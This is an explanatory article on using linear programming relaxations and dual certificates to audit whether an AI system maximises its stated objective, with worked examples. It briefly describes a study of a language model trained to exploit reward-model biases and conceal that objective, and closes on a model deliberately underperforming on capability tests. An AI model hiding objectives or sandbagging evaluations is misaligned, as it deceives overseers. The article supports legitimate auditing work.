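# Linear programming relaxations for auditing what an AI system is maximising

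## Linear programs, objectives and what an auditor can observe

Linear programming finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum of quantities that must stay within linear limits. George Dantzig developed it in 1946 and 1947 for planning problems in the US Air Force, some years after Leonid Kantorovich had worked on production schedules in the Soviet Union. Firms in transport, energy, telecommunications and manufacturing now use it routinely. Many practical decisions do not quite fit the method because they come in whole units. For example, a company either opens a warehouse or does not. A planner can then drop the whole-unit requirement and solve the easier problem that remains, which is called a linear programming relaxation. Its answer is a limit on what any real plan could achieve.

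Such a limit is also useful to an auditor of an AI system, someone who checks from outside whether the system does what its developer says it does. Developers often describe systems that set prices, place bids or allocate work as maximising something, such as revenue. An auditor who can calculate the most that any system could have earned under the same conditions can compare that figure with what this system earned. If the system earned far less, it may be bad at maximising revenue, or it may be pursuing something else.

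### A linear program with two variables

Suppose that an AI system plans the daily load of a small delivery firm. It sends $x$ hundred standard parcels and $y$ hundred express parcels. The vans hold 1,000 parcels in total. An express parcel takes three times as long to sort as a standard one, and the staff have time for the equivalent of 1,800 standard parcels. The firm earns 2 dollars on a standard parcel and 3 dollars on an express one, so the profit in hundreds of dollars is $2x + 3y$, and the system's task is to

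$$\text{maximise } 2x+3y \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+y\le 10,\quad x+3y\le 18,\quad x\ge 0,\quad y\ge 0.$$

The objective is the rule that gives every plan a number, here the profit. Researchers in reinforcement learning call it the reward function. Each inequality is a constraint, and the plans that satisfy all the constraints form the feasible set. A linear program (LP) is a problem in which the objective is a weighted sum and the constraints are linear equalities or inequalities.

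With $x$ on the horizontal axis and $y$ on the vertical, the feasible set is a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0), (6, 4) and (0, 6). Plans that earn the same profit lie on a straight line, and the lines for different profits are parallel. As such a line slides towards higher profit, it last touches the region at the corner (6, 4). The best plan is therefore 600 standard and 400 express parcels, for a profit of 2,400 dollars. The neighbouring corners, (10, 0) and (0, 6), earn 2,000 and 1,800 dollars.

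The best plan sits at a corner because every other point of the region is a weighted average of corners, and its profit is the same weighted average of their profits. An average cannot exceed the largest number that goes into it. The plan (3, 5), for instance, lies halfway between (6, 4) and (0, 6), and its profit of 2,100 dollars is halfway between theirs. When the equal-profit lines are parallel to an edge, every plan on that edge is equally good, including the corners at its two ends. The argument requires a region that is bounded and contains at least one plan. Contradictory constraints leave no plan, and an unbounded region may allow the objective to grow without limit.

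Larger problems have the same form, written compactly as maximising $c^T x$ subject to $Ax \le b$. Here $x$ is the list of variables, $c$ holds their weights in the objective, and each row of $A$, with the matching entry of $b$, is one constraint. In *Principles for Teaching Linear Programming*, Huiberts recommends this form over the alternatives, partly because it keeps the geometry easy to see, so that a problem with three variables can be drawn as a solid. The argument about corners still holds for a problem with ten thousand variables, even though it can't be drawn.

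### Relaxations, and how hard they are to solve

When choices come in whole units, the feasible set consists of separate points. The convex hull of those points is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. Its corners are themselves feasible choices, so a linear program over the hull would give the exact answer. But describing the hull may take exponentially many inequalities, so planners usually use a larger region with a shorter description.

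A relaxation keeps the objective and enlarges the feasible set. All the real choices remain available, so the best value of the relaxed problem is at least as high as the true best value. It may be higher, by a factor called the integrality gap. A companion problem called the dual provides a proof of the bound that anyone can check.

Solving the relaxed problem is the easy part. Dantzig's simplex method of 1947 moves along the edges of the region from corner to corner, never to a worse one, until it reaches the best. It is fast on practical problems, although Victor Klee and George Minty constructed examples on which the number of steps grows exponentially. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that a different algorithm can solve any linear program in polynomial time, meaning that the running time never exceeds some fixed power of the problem's size. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture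 is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that this size includes the number of bits needed to write down $A$, $b$ and $c$, so longer numbers may require more arithmetic steps as well as more work in each step. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints.

Whether linear programming has a strongly polynomial algorithm was a famous open problem until 24 November 2026, when OpenAI released one that its AI had found. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports this result and another from the same day, a disproof of the conjecture that a fairly short walk along the edges of a polytope always connects any two of its corners. The new algorithm changes little for auditors in practice, because existing software already solves most of the linear programs they need quickly, and a guarantee of speed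 does not help with the difficult step of writing down the right objective and constraints.

Such guarantees may also matter little in practice. Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, written a few weeks before the November results, points out that a running time proportional to $n^{1000}$ counts as polynomial but is useless. Similarly, the result about edges rules out a polynomial running time for the textbook simplex method, but the smallest counterexample has a dimension of about $10^{10^{19}}$, and Huiberts notes that real simplex software differs from the textbook method in many ways, such as slightly perturbing the constraints.

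Problems with whole-number variables, by contrast, are NP-hard in general, so no known method solves all of them in polynomial time. This is the usual reason for working with a relaxation, but it is weaker than it was. In *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, Rybin (2026) tested a single agent running OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on ten problems from MIPLIB, a public collection of such problems. Nine years of work on solvers had failed to find or prove an optimal solution to these ten. The agent outperformed all human-designed software at finding and proving optimal solutions, within 30 to 60 minutes. An auditor may therefore be able to find the true optimum in some cases where only a bound was available a year ago. Relaxations remain useful, since the agent itself used ordinary LP solvers for parts of its work.

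### Stated and hidden objectives

The stated objective is the one the developer or operator says the system pursues. A hidden objective is any other objective that shapes the system's choices, whether or not anyone intended it. In the delivery firm, the stated objective is profit. If a carrier paid the company that built the planning system a commission on express parcels, and the system favoured express parcels as a result, the number of express parcels would be a hidden objective. The system could also acquire this objective by accident, if its training data came from a season when express parcels were unusually profitable.

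Hidden objectives are not purely hypothetical in language models, although the clearest example is one that researchers planted. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known biases in a reward model, the component that scores answers during training, and trained it not to reveal that it was doing so. Teams who did not know the objective then tried to discover it. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), several teams succeeded, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without those samples failed. *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of auditing tools on models with implanted behaviours, gives the count as three teams out of four. Linear programming makes no use of training data. Its raw material is what a system chose and what else it could have chosen, and with that material an auditor may ask three questions:

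- Does the system maximise the stated objective?
- Which objectives would explain its choices?
- How far could some other objective have been served?

In the delivery firm example, a system that sends 600 standard and 400 express parcels maximises profit, but the same plan would also be best under any objective that values an express parcel at least as much as a standard parcel and at most three times as much. A system that valued express parcels at exactly double would choose the identical plan, and inspecting that plan could not reveal the difference. If the firm would not notice, or not mind, losing a tenth of its profit, the system could also serve another objective by sending 360 standard and 480 express parcels, 80 more express parcels a day than in the most profitable plan. All of this assumes that the system behaves as if it maximised something, which is open to doubt for language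 models.

### What an auditor may have

An auditor may have data only on the choices. An auditor who has a log of each day's parcels, but no information about vans or staff, cannot answer any of the three questions, because the recorded plan might have been the only one possible. The auditor can calculate what the plan earned but has no alternatives to compare it with. It helps if the auditor can reconstruct the constraints, such as the capacity of the vans, from other sources.

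Aldridge (2026), in *Evaluating AI Investment Strategies*, offers a partial way round the missing alternatives. The method applies to systems that minimise a linear cost, and it estimates regret, the amount by which a system did worse than the best available decision. Under certain conditions, expected regret equals the covariance between the costs that the system faced and the decisions that it took:

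$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(c)] = \text{Cov}(c, \hat{\pi}(c)),$$

where $c$ is the list of costs and $\hat{\pi}(c)$ the system's decision. The auditor needs a record of costs and decisions, and no list of what the system declined. The main condition is that the system's average decision matches the best decision at average costs. For an auditor who suspects a hidden objective, this assumes a good deal of what is in question. Imagine that the delivery system sends 600 express parcels and nothing else every day, regardless of how the profit on each kind of parcel moves around its average. The decision never varies, so the covariance is zero, yet the firm loses an average of 600 dollars a day compared with the best fixed plan. Aldridge's formula has a correction term for such cases, but to calculate it one has to know the best decision, and therefore the feasible set.

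An auditor learns much more from seeing the declined options as well as the choices. The auditor can check whether any declined option would have scored higher on the stated objective, and each comparison narrows the range of objectives that fit. Let $a$ be the value of a standard parcel to the system and $b$ the value of an express one. A system that picks (6, 4) over (10, 0) must have $6a + 4b \ge 10a$, so $b \ge a$. Picking (6, 4) over (0, 6) requires $6a + 4b \ge 6b$, so $b \le 3a$. Together, these inequalities give the range stated above. Inferring an objective from observed optimal choices is called inverse optimisation, and *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) studies the linear case, in which an agent repeatedly selects an action from a set of feasible ones. The declined options also give some evidence about other objectives, because the auditor can look for one that would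 have served another purpose better at little loss of profit.

Comparisons of this kind can mislead when one choice affects the next. A system that turns down a profitable parcel in the morning may be keeping space for a better one in the afternoon. To allow for this, the auditor needs a model of how actions change the environment: the possible states, the actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) starts from such a model, with the reward left out, and describes a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Linear constraints define the set of frequencies that a policy could produce, and the total reward is a weighted sum of those frequencies, so maximising it is again a linear program. With the model and a record of behaviour, an auditor can address all three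 questions for a system that plans ahead. The auditor needs only the model to work out how far another objective could have been served, because that depends on what was possible, not on what the system did.

Sometimes only aggregate scores are available, such as a quarter's profit. If the auditor also knows the constraints, they can compare the score with the LP bound. A score that reaches the bound proves that the system maximised the stated objective. A lower score is ambiguous, since the cause may be a hidden objective, poor performance or a bound that no real plan can reach. Scores are little help in identifying which objectives would explain the behaviour, because very different plans can produce the same score. In the delivery firm, a profit of 2,000 dollars is compatible with no express parcels and with as many as 533, though the upper figure limits how far the system can have favoured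 express parcels.

### Audits of frontier models so far

As of December 2026, no published audit of a frontier model appears to rely on an LP relaxation. *AuditBench* discusses tools including probes that read a model's internal activity for signs of a particular behaviour, and other models trained to answer questions about that activity. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) is closer in its aims because it infers language models' objectives from their outputs, but it produces a probability distribution over reward functions rather than a bound. Aldridge's audit needs only inputs and outputs, and its test cases are trading strategies on stock returns from 2016 to 2025.

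Language models have also built relaxations. In *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (2026), one agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proposes a new constraint with a proof that it is valid, and another checks the proof and searches for counterexamples. A human verifies the final relaxation, and an explicit solution of the dual problem certifies the bound. These relaxations are for a mathematical problem, not for auditing the model.

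The methods for an LP-based audit therefore have to come from operations research, inverse reinforcement learning and economics, where researchers proved them for settings with a known list of options and a number for each outcome. A language model's options at any moment are all the texts it could write, and an auditor would have to reduce them to something far smaller before a linear program could represent them.

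## How a relaxation bounds the best achievable value

Because a relaxation keeps every real choice available, its best value cannot be lower than the true one. If $S$ is the feasible set and $R$ is any larger set that contains it,

$$\max_{x\in S} c^Tx \;\le\; \max_{x\in R} c^Tx.$$

The auditor chooses $R$ so that the maximum value over $R$ is easy to calculate. This maximum is an upper bound on the value of every real plan. In a minimisation problem, the same argument gives a lower bound. It is difficult to choose an $R$ that is not too large, and an upper bound far above any achievable value is useless even though it is correct.

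### Three tasks in ten hours

Suppose an AI agent has 10 hours to work and three tasks available. Each task is indivisible, so completing half of it earns nothing.

| Task | Hours | Worth | Worth per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 60 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 45 | 9 |
| C | 5 | 40 | 8 |

A and B together would take 11 hours, and so would A and C. The best real choice is B and C, the only pair that fits. It fills the ten hours exactly and is worth 85. An agent that started with the most valuable task would do A, have four hours left, and finish with 60.

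Let $x_A$ be 1 if the agent does task A and 0 if it does not, and similarly for the other two. The relaxation allows these variables to take any value between 0 and 1:

$$\text{maximise } 60x_A+45x_B+40x_C \quad \text{subject to} \quad 6x_A+5x_B+5x_C\le 10,\quad 0\le x_A,x_B,x_C\le 1.$$

With only one scarce resource, the solution is to spend each hour where it earns the most. Task A takes the first six hours, and the remaining four are enough for four fifths of B, for a total of $60 + 36 = 96$. No agent could carry out this plan, but 96 is still a ceiling on the value of every plan it could carry out. The auditor can lower the ceiling to 95 here, because every real plan is worth a multiple of five.

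### Dual certificates

The auditor may not want to rely on the software that produced the figure of 96, and the developer of the agent may want to rely on it even less. Fortunately there is a short proof. Charge the agent 9 for every hour it uses, and a further 6 for doing task A. Task A then costs $9\times 6 + 6 = 60$, which is exactly its worth. Task B costs 45, also its worth, and task C costs 45, which is more than its worth of 40. Since no task is worth more than its charges, no plan is worth more than its total charges, and these cannot exceed $9\times 10 + 6 = 96$. In symbols,

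$$60x_A+45x_B+40x_C \;\le\; 9\,(6x_A+5x_B+5x_C)+6x_A \;\le\; 9\cdot 10+6\cdot 1 \;=\; 96.$$

The numbers 9 and 6 are multipliers, one for each constraint in the proof. A set of multipliers that proves a bound this way is a dual certificate.

The same argument works for any linear program. Write the constraints as $Mx\le b$ and $x\ge 0$, with $M$ in place of the usual $A$ because A is already a task. Choose a multiplier $y_i\ge 0$ for each constraint so that the charges on every variable cover its weight in the objective, which means that $M^Ty\ge c$. Then for every feasible $x$,

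$$\begin{aligned} c^Tx &\le (M^Ty)^Tx && \text{because } M^Ty\ge c \text{ and } x\ge 0,\\ &= y^T(Mx) && \text{by reordering the sum,}\\ &\le y^Tb && \text{because } Mx\le b \text{ and } y\ge 0. \end{aligned}$$

This result is weak duality. Finding the multipliers that give the lowest ceiling is itself a linear program, the dual of the original one. A stronger theorem is that if the original program has a finite optimum, the lowest ceiling equals it. In the example, the fractional plan earns 96 and the certificate proves that no fractional plan can earn more, so the plan and the certificate are both optimal. For the delivery firm, multipliers of 1.5 on van space and 0.5 on sorting time give $1.5\times 10+0.5\times 18=24$, which confirms the profit of 2,400 dollars.

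Checking a certificate takes only multiplication and addition, even if finding it took hours of computing. The multipliers do not have to be the best ones. Multipliers of 10 per hour and 0 on A also cover every task, and they prove a ceiling of 100. So if a solver's multipliers have small rounding errors, the auditor can raise them slightly and still have a valid proof.

A certificate does not prove that the constraints describe the agent's real situation. If the agent had 11 hours rather than 10, it could do A and B for 105, so the ceiling of 96 would be false even though the arithmetic was correct. Allowing the agent more options than it had is a much less serious mistake, since it only makes the ceiling higher than necessary. An auditor who is unsure whether the agent had 10 hours or 11 should therefore assume 11, for which the same multipliers give a ceiling of $9\times 11+6=105$.

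### Cuts

The integrality gap is the ratio of the LP bound to the true optimum, here $96/85\approx 1.13$. An agent that does B and C makes the best possible choice but still falls 11 short of the LP bound. The auditor needs a tighter relaxation to avoid suspecting such an agent.

The usual way to get one is to add cuts, extra inequalities that every real choice satisfies and some fractional choices violate. No real plan includes both A and B, so the auditor may add $x_A+x_B\le 1$. The plan with all of A and four fifths of B violates this. The best fractional plan is now A with four fifths of C, and the bound falls to 92. A second cut, $x_A+x_C\le 1$, rules out that plan too, and the bound falls to 85. The new certificate puts a multiplier of 45 on the first cut and 40 on the second:

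$$60x_A+45x_B+40x_C \;\le\; 45(x_A+x_B)+40(x_A+x_C) \;\le\; 45+40 \;=\; 85.$$

The limit on hours no longer appears in this proof, although it is the reason why the cuts are valid. Anyone who checks the certificate must therefore check the cuts as well. Here it is enough to notice that six hours and five hours make eleven. When the reason is less obvious, a proof can often come from multipliers and rounding. Take one sixth of the constraint on hours and add one sixth of the constraint $x_B\le 1$. The result is

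$$x_A+x_B+\tfrac{5}{6}x_C\le \tfrac{11}{6},$$

so $x_A+x_B$ is at most 11/6. In a real plan $x_A+x_B$ is a whole number, so it is at most 1.

Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson introduced the cutting-plane method in 1954 to solve a large travelling salesman problem, using cuts suited to that problem. Ralph Gomory extended the method to general integer programs in 1958. In principle, enough cuts reduce the relaxation to the convex hull of the real choices, but each cut makes the linear program larger and slower to solve. Software therefore adds only cuts that the current fractional solution violates, and usually stops before the bound is exact.

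### Branch and bound, and Lagrangian relaxation

The auditor can also split the problem into cases instead of adding inequalities. In the original relaxation $x_B$ is 4/5, so one case sets it to 0 and the other sets it to 1. Without B, the best fractional plan is worth 92. With B, five hours remain, which is enough for five sixths of A, and the best fractional plan is worth 95. Every real plan falls into one of the two cases, so the upper bound is now 95. This method, called branch and bound, keeps splitting any case with a bound above the value of the best real plan found so far, and discards the rest. For the three tasks, it has to examine nine linear programs to prove that 85 is optimal, although there are only eight combinations of tasks. On large problems it can be very effective, because it often discards enormous numbers of combinations at once.

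In the worst case, the number of cases still grows exponentially with the size of the problem. An auditor who runs out of time can use the highest bound among the remaining cases, which is a valid ceiling at every stage. The proof is longer than a single certificate because it needs a set of multipliers for every discarded case, and a difficult problem may have millions of discarded cases.

Lagrangian relaxation replaces a constraint with a penalty. Suppose the auditor drops the ten-hour limit and instead adjusts each plan's value, subtracting a penalty of $\lambda$ for every hour used and adding a credit of $10\lambda$. A plan within the limit uses at most ten hours, so its penalty never exceeds the credit and its adjusted value is at least its real value. The highest adjusted value of any plan, including plans that take too long, is therefore a ceiling on the best achievable value. With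 $\lambda = 9$, the credit is 90, task A adds 6, task B adds nothing, and task C would subtract 5, so the ceiling is again 96.

This equals the LP bound because, without the limit on hours, the agent can decide on each task separately, so requiring whole tasks makes no difference. Lagrangian relaxation improves on the LP bound only if requiring whole units matters in the remaining problem and the auditor can still solve that problem exactly. For example, suppose the auditor keeps the rule that A excludes both B and C. Only five plans then remain, including doing nothing. At a price of zero, the best of them is worth 85, so the bound is exact.

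The method is most useful when one shared constraint ties together many small problems, such as a budget that covers a hundred delivery vans. Replacing the budget limit with a penalty on spending separates the vans, so the auditor can solve for each one individually. But the auditor must solve all the small problems exactly for every penalty they try, and finding a good penalty may take many attempts. As with multipliers, a poor penalty gives a ceiling that is valid but higher than necessary.

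### How large the gap can be

For problems like the three tasks, with one limit on hours and no task too long to do by itself, the integrality gap never exceeds two. The best fractional plan divides at most one task. The tasks it includes in full form a real plan, and so does the divided task alone, done in full. Together these two plans are worth at least as much as the fractional plan, so the better one is worth at least half as much.

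Vertex cover is a standard example of a problem where the gap is nearly as large as its upper limit. Suppose that a city wants to install cameras at road junctions so that every street has a camera on at least one of its ends, and wants to use as few cameras as possible. In the language of graphs, junctions are vertices and streets are edges. The relaxation is

$$\text{minimise } \sum_v x_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_u+x_v\ge 1 \text{ for every edge } uv,\quad x_v\ge 0.$$

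In a complete graph, an edge joins every pair of vertices. With $n$ vertices, any real solution needs at least $n-1$ cameras, since two junctions without cameras would leave the street between them uncovered. The relaxation can put half a camera at each junction, for a total of $n/2$. No fractional solution uses less, because a multiplier of $1/(n-1)$ on each edge proves a floor of $n/2$. The integrality gap is therefore

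$$\frac{n-1}{n/2}=2-\frac{2}{n}.$$

When every pair of junctions is connected and all junctions cost the same, the ratio of the cheapest vertex cover's cost to the relaxation's optimum is 1.8 for ten junctions and 1.98 for a hundred. It approaches two as the number of junctions $n$ grows, and it cannot exceed two on any graph. This is because at least one end of every edge has a value of one half or more in a fractional solution, so rounding those values up to 1 and the others down to 0 gives a real cover at no more than double the cost.

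An audit usually needs an upper bound on achievable value, and the same kind of relaxation can be much looser for upper bounds than for lower bounds. An agent with 100 equally valuable tasks, any two of which conflict, can do only one. If the linear program has a separate constraint, $x_u+x_v\le 1$, for each conflicting pair, then doing half of every task is feasible and the LP bound is 50 tasks. The ratio of this bound to the true maximum grows in proportion to the number of tasks. Replacing all the pairwise constraints with the single constraint that the 100 variables add up to at most 1 makes the bound exact. Two correct descriptions of the same choices can therefore give very different bounds, so the auditor should try to improve the description before drawing any conclusion from an agent's failure to reach the bound.

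### What no efficient method can improve

Improving the description works for some problems, but results from October 2026 show that it has a limit for others. *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026) describes what was known just before those results. Efficient algorithms could approximate the smallest vertex cover within a factor of two, and researchers had proved that approximating it within any fixed factor below $\sqrt{2}\approx 1.41$ was NP-hard. It was not known whether an efficient algorithm could achieve a factor in between, such as 1.7.

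Much of the work on this question relied on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. In a unique game, each variable takes one of a fixed number of values, and each constraint links two variables so that the value of either determines the other. If all the constraints can hold at once, a solution is easy to find by guessing one variable's value and following the constraints from there. The conjecture states that, with enough possible values, it is NP-hard to distinguish a game in which 99% of the constraints can hold together from one in which at most 1% can, and likewise for percentages closer to 100 and 0. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) calls the conjecture an iconic question in the study of how difficult problems are.

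On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* a collection of results from an unreleased internal model. The next day, Fortnow (2026) reported in *Open No More* that the collection consisted of 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. One manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, and the proof checker Lean has verified a version of the proof. Another proves that approximating vertex cover within any fixed factor below two is NP-hard, even on simple unweighted graphs. This proof does not use the conjecture, according to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index that Fortnow had Anthropic's Claude compile. The same result also follows from the first proof, because Khot and Oded Regev had already shown that the conjecture implies it.

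Suppose a fast method could calculate a floor $L$ for every graph such that the smallest cover was never larger than $1.9L$. The floor would then estimate the size of the smallest cover within a factor of 1.9, which is NP-hard. An efficient method for one NP-hard problem gives an efficient method for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP. Unless P equals NP, no bound computable in polynomial time can be uniformly tighter than the simple half-camera relaxation by any fixed factor. This includes bounds from linear programs with added cuts and from any relaxation that an AI system may invent.

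Similar limits apply to maximisation. The Max-Cut problem is to divide the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. In 1995, Michel Goemans and David Williamson found an efficient algorithm that achieves at least 0.878 of the maximum. It uses a semidefinite program, a more powerful relaxation than a linear one, in which vectors replace numbers. The upper bound it gives is never more than about 14% above the true maximum. Previously, approximating Max-Cut was known to be NP-hard only for ratios above 16/17, or about 0.941. OpenAI's collection proves it NP-hard for every ratio above the Goemans–Williamson constant, so here too the known relaxation is the best possible in general. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The Mathocalypse* that, if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, even a slight improvement on what semidefinite relaxation gives is NP-hard for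 a whole range of optimisation problems.

These theorems concern the worst case over all graphs, so an auditor may still find a much tighter bound, or even the exact optimum, for the particular problem a system faced. They also do not apply to every type of problem. When the only constraint is a limit on hours, as with the three tasks, efficient algorithms can come within any chosen percentage of the true optimum.

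### Bin packing

The same collection contains a result about one of the tightest relaxations in use. In bin packing, the task is to fit items of various sizes into as few bins of size 1 as possible. An AI system that assigns computing jobs to servers faces a problem of this kind. The standard relaxation, the configuration LP, has a variable for every set of items that fits into one bin:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_U y_U \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{U\ni i} y_U\ge 1 \text{ for every item } i,\quad y_U\ge 0,$$

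where $U$ ranges over those sets. With three items of size one half, the relaxation can use half a bin for each of the three possible pairs, for a total of 1.5. The real minimum is 2. The number of sets may be exponential, but algorithms can solve the program as accurately as needed without listing them all.

For decades, the real minimum seemed to stay very close to this bound. One conjecture held that rounding the LP value up and adding one bin would always be enough. OpenAI's paper refutes this by constructing, for any fixed number, a set of items whose real minimum exceeds the LP value by more than that number of bins. It also proves that finding a packing within any fixed number of bins of the minimum is NP-hard. These results measure the gap as a difference in bins, not a ratio. An efficient algorithm by Rebecca Hoberg and Thomas Rothvoss always comes within a constant multiple of $\log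 \mathrm{OPT}$ bins of the minimum, where OPT is the minimum number of bins, so its percentage error approaches zero as OPT grows.

Doron-Arad (2026), in *Additive Ω(log∗ OPT) Gap for Bin Packing with Three Items per Bin*, strengthened both parts. The gap can be at least a constant times $\log^* \mathrm{OPT}$, even if every item has a size arbitrarily close to one third. The function $\log^*$ counts how many times one must take the base-two logarithm of a number before the result is at most 1. It grows so slowly that its value is only 5 for $2^{65536}$, a number with almost 20,000 digits. Doron-Arad also showed how to convert any bin packing problem into one with at most three items per bin. If the original problem has a gap of $g$ bins, the new one has a gap of at least $(g-3)/96$. This confirms, up to constants, a conjecture that the hardest cases have three items per bin.

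The original result may not have been checked by computer. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that 42% of the collection's results came with a complete Lean certificate, but Doron-Arad works through OpenAI's bin-packing construction in detail and mentions no Lean version of it.

Even so, the result should not worry an auditor who uses the configuration LP, because the bad examples are far too large to arise in practice. Part of the construction is a tree that grows in phases. It has 10 leaves after the second phase and 699,050 after the third, and with the constants in Doron-Arad's proof it needs more than $10^{28}$ phases. If a system used 1,040 servers where the LP bound was 1,000, this kind of gap would not plausibly explain the extra 40.

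### The assumption behind the hardness results

The proof that some bin-packing problems have a large gap relies on no unproved assumption. However, the theorems about what efficient algorithms cannot do for vertex cover, Max-Cut and bin packing all assume that P is not equal to NP. Fortnow notes that nothing in the October collection brings us closer to knowing whether P equals NP.

They do not assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the stronger claim that the logic problem 3-SAT requires exponential time, which OpenAI's AI refuted later the same month. The refutation provides an algorithm that runs faster than exponential time but not in polynomial time. For example, $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ is far below $2^n$ for large $n$ but eventually exceeds every polynomial. The refutation does weaken any estimate of how long the hardest cases must take, so an auditor with enough computing time may be able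 to solve somewhat larger problems exactly than the hypothesis would have allowed.

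## Judging a system against its stated objective

To judge a system exactly, an auditor would compare the value $V$ that it achieved with the true optimum. The difference is the system's regret. The optimum is often unknown, but the auditor can confine it between two numbers. The LP bound $U$ is a ceiling. A floor comes from any alternative plan that the auditor can write down and that the system could have carried out. If the best such plan is worth $L$, then

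$$L-V\;\le\;\text{regret}\;\le\;U-V.$$

The right-hand side is the shortfall. The auditor also needs a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the largest regret they are willing to overlook, and should fix it before seeing the results. There are then three possible verdicts:

- certified near-optimal, if $U-V\le\varepsilon$;
- proved short, if $L-V>\varepsilon$;
- undecided, in every other case.

Suppose the agent with ten hours and three tasks did B and C, worth 85, and the tolerance is 5. The first relaxation gives a ceiling of 96, so the shortfall is 11, which exceeds the tolerance. The auditor will not find a better plan either, because B and C is the best possible choice, so the verdict is undecided. Adding only the first of the two cuts still leaves a shortfall of 7. With both cuts the shortfall is zero, and the verdict becomes certified near-optimal.

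If the agent did only A, worth 60, the auditor can point to B and C, which are worth 85 together, to show that the agent's regret is at least 25. The auditor doesn't need a relaxation to show this.

$U$ and $L$ can come from different people. A developer has a reason to look for a dual certificate that lowers $U$, and a critic has a reason to look for a plan that raises $L$. The auditor can check the certificate or the plan without trusting the person or AI system that supplied it.

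Mistakes about the constraints affect $U$ and $L$ in opposite ways. An auditor who is unsure whether the agent had 10 hours or 11 should assume 11 for the ceiling, as before, but 10 for the floor, because a floor is safe only if the agent could have carried out the plan it is based on. For the agent that did B and C, this gives $U=105$ and $L=85$, so its regret is between 0 and 20. To narrow this range, the auditor has to find out how many hours the agent had. More cuts would not help, because A and B would both have been possible with 11 hours.

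The same test applies to a current problem in running language models. A reasoning model can spend more or less computation on a question, and an operator may want the highest average accuracy within an average compute budget $B$. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) relaxes this problem by letting the system choose randomly among compute levels for each question, and then puts a price $\lambda\ge 0$ on compute. For $N$ questions, no allocation can have an average accuracy above

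$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_b\,\bigl[\mathrm{Acc}(x_i,b)-\lambda\,C(b)\bigr]+\lambda B,$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(x_i,b)$ is the accuracy on question $x_i$ at compute level $b$, and $C(b)$ is the cost of that level. This is a Lagrangian relaxation of the kind described above.

Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. A short attempt uses 1 unit and a long one uses 5, with an average budget of 3 units per question. Accuracy on easy questions is 90% with a short attempt and 92% with a long one. On hard questions it is 30% and 70%. At a price of 0.1 per unit, the ceiling on accuracy is 80%. Giving short attempts to the easy questions and long attempts to the hard ones reaches it. A system that gave long attempts to a random half of the questions would use the same budget but reach 70.5%, which is 9.5 percentage points below the ceiling.

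### Why a system may fall short

That system might have no hidden objective and just be unable to tell which questions are hard before attempting them. In that case the 80% plan was not available to it, and the auditor should compare its performance with that of the best plan that uses only the information it had.

The agent that did only A may simply follow a rule of starting with the most valuable task, which loses 25 here, and have no hidden objective. Such a rule produces the same error every time, so consistent losses are not enough to distinguish a hidden objective from a crude method.

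The auditor may also have missed a constraint. If maintenance took one of the agent's ten hours, no two tasks would have fitted into the remaining nine. The plan worth 85 would then have been infeasible, doing A would have been the best choice, and the regret would have been zero instead of 25.

Researchers who infer objectives from decisions have the same difficulty. The survey *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) lists noisy measurements, inconsistent behaviour and unobserved context as reasons why there may be no parameters that make all the recorded decisions optimal. An earlier paper with the same title (Chan, Lee and Terekhov, 2015) adds that the model may be simpler than the process that produced the decisions. One of its measures of misfit is the duality gap, the difference in objective value between the observed decision and an optimal one. An auditor cannot tell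 from this gap alone whether the fault lies in the system or in the model.

Incompetence is the easiest of these explanations to test, because an auditor can measure what a system is able to do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, replaced the true optimum with the best performance that a model's own abilities would allow. Their measure is

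$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_c}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi'}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]},$$

where $R_\pi$ is the reward the model actually earned, $\pi_0$ acts at random, and $\Pi_c$ contains all policies with the same level of the relevant abilities $c$. A score of 1 means that the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean that the researchers had underestimated what the model could do.

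In one of their tasks, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure each one any number of times, with a random error of about 10% in each measurement. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate the height of a block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the tower task with errors of that size to see how tall the towers should have been.

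With five blocks, two chosen at random have an average total height of 15 centimetres, and the tallest two average 17.5. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 17.2, but its towers average 16.1. Its score is then $1.1/2.2=0.5$. Of the 1.4 centimetres it loses compared with perfect play, 0.3 are due to poor measurement and 1.1 to not using the ability it has.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, all since superseded. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Models often took too few measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task, and prompts meant to motivate them helped only somewhat. So even a loss that incompetence does not explain may come from something like lack of effort. The method also relies on the model doing its best when the researchers measure its abilities. A model that deliberately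 did badly on the separate measuring task would appear less able than it is, and its poor towers would look like its best work.

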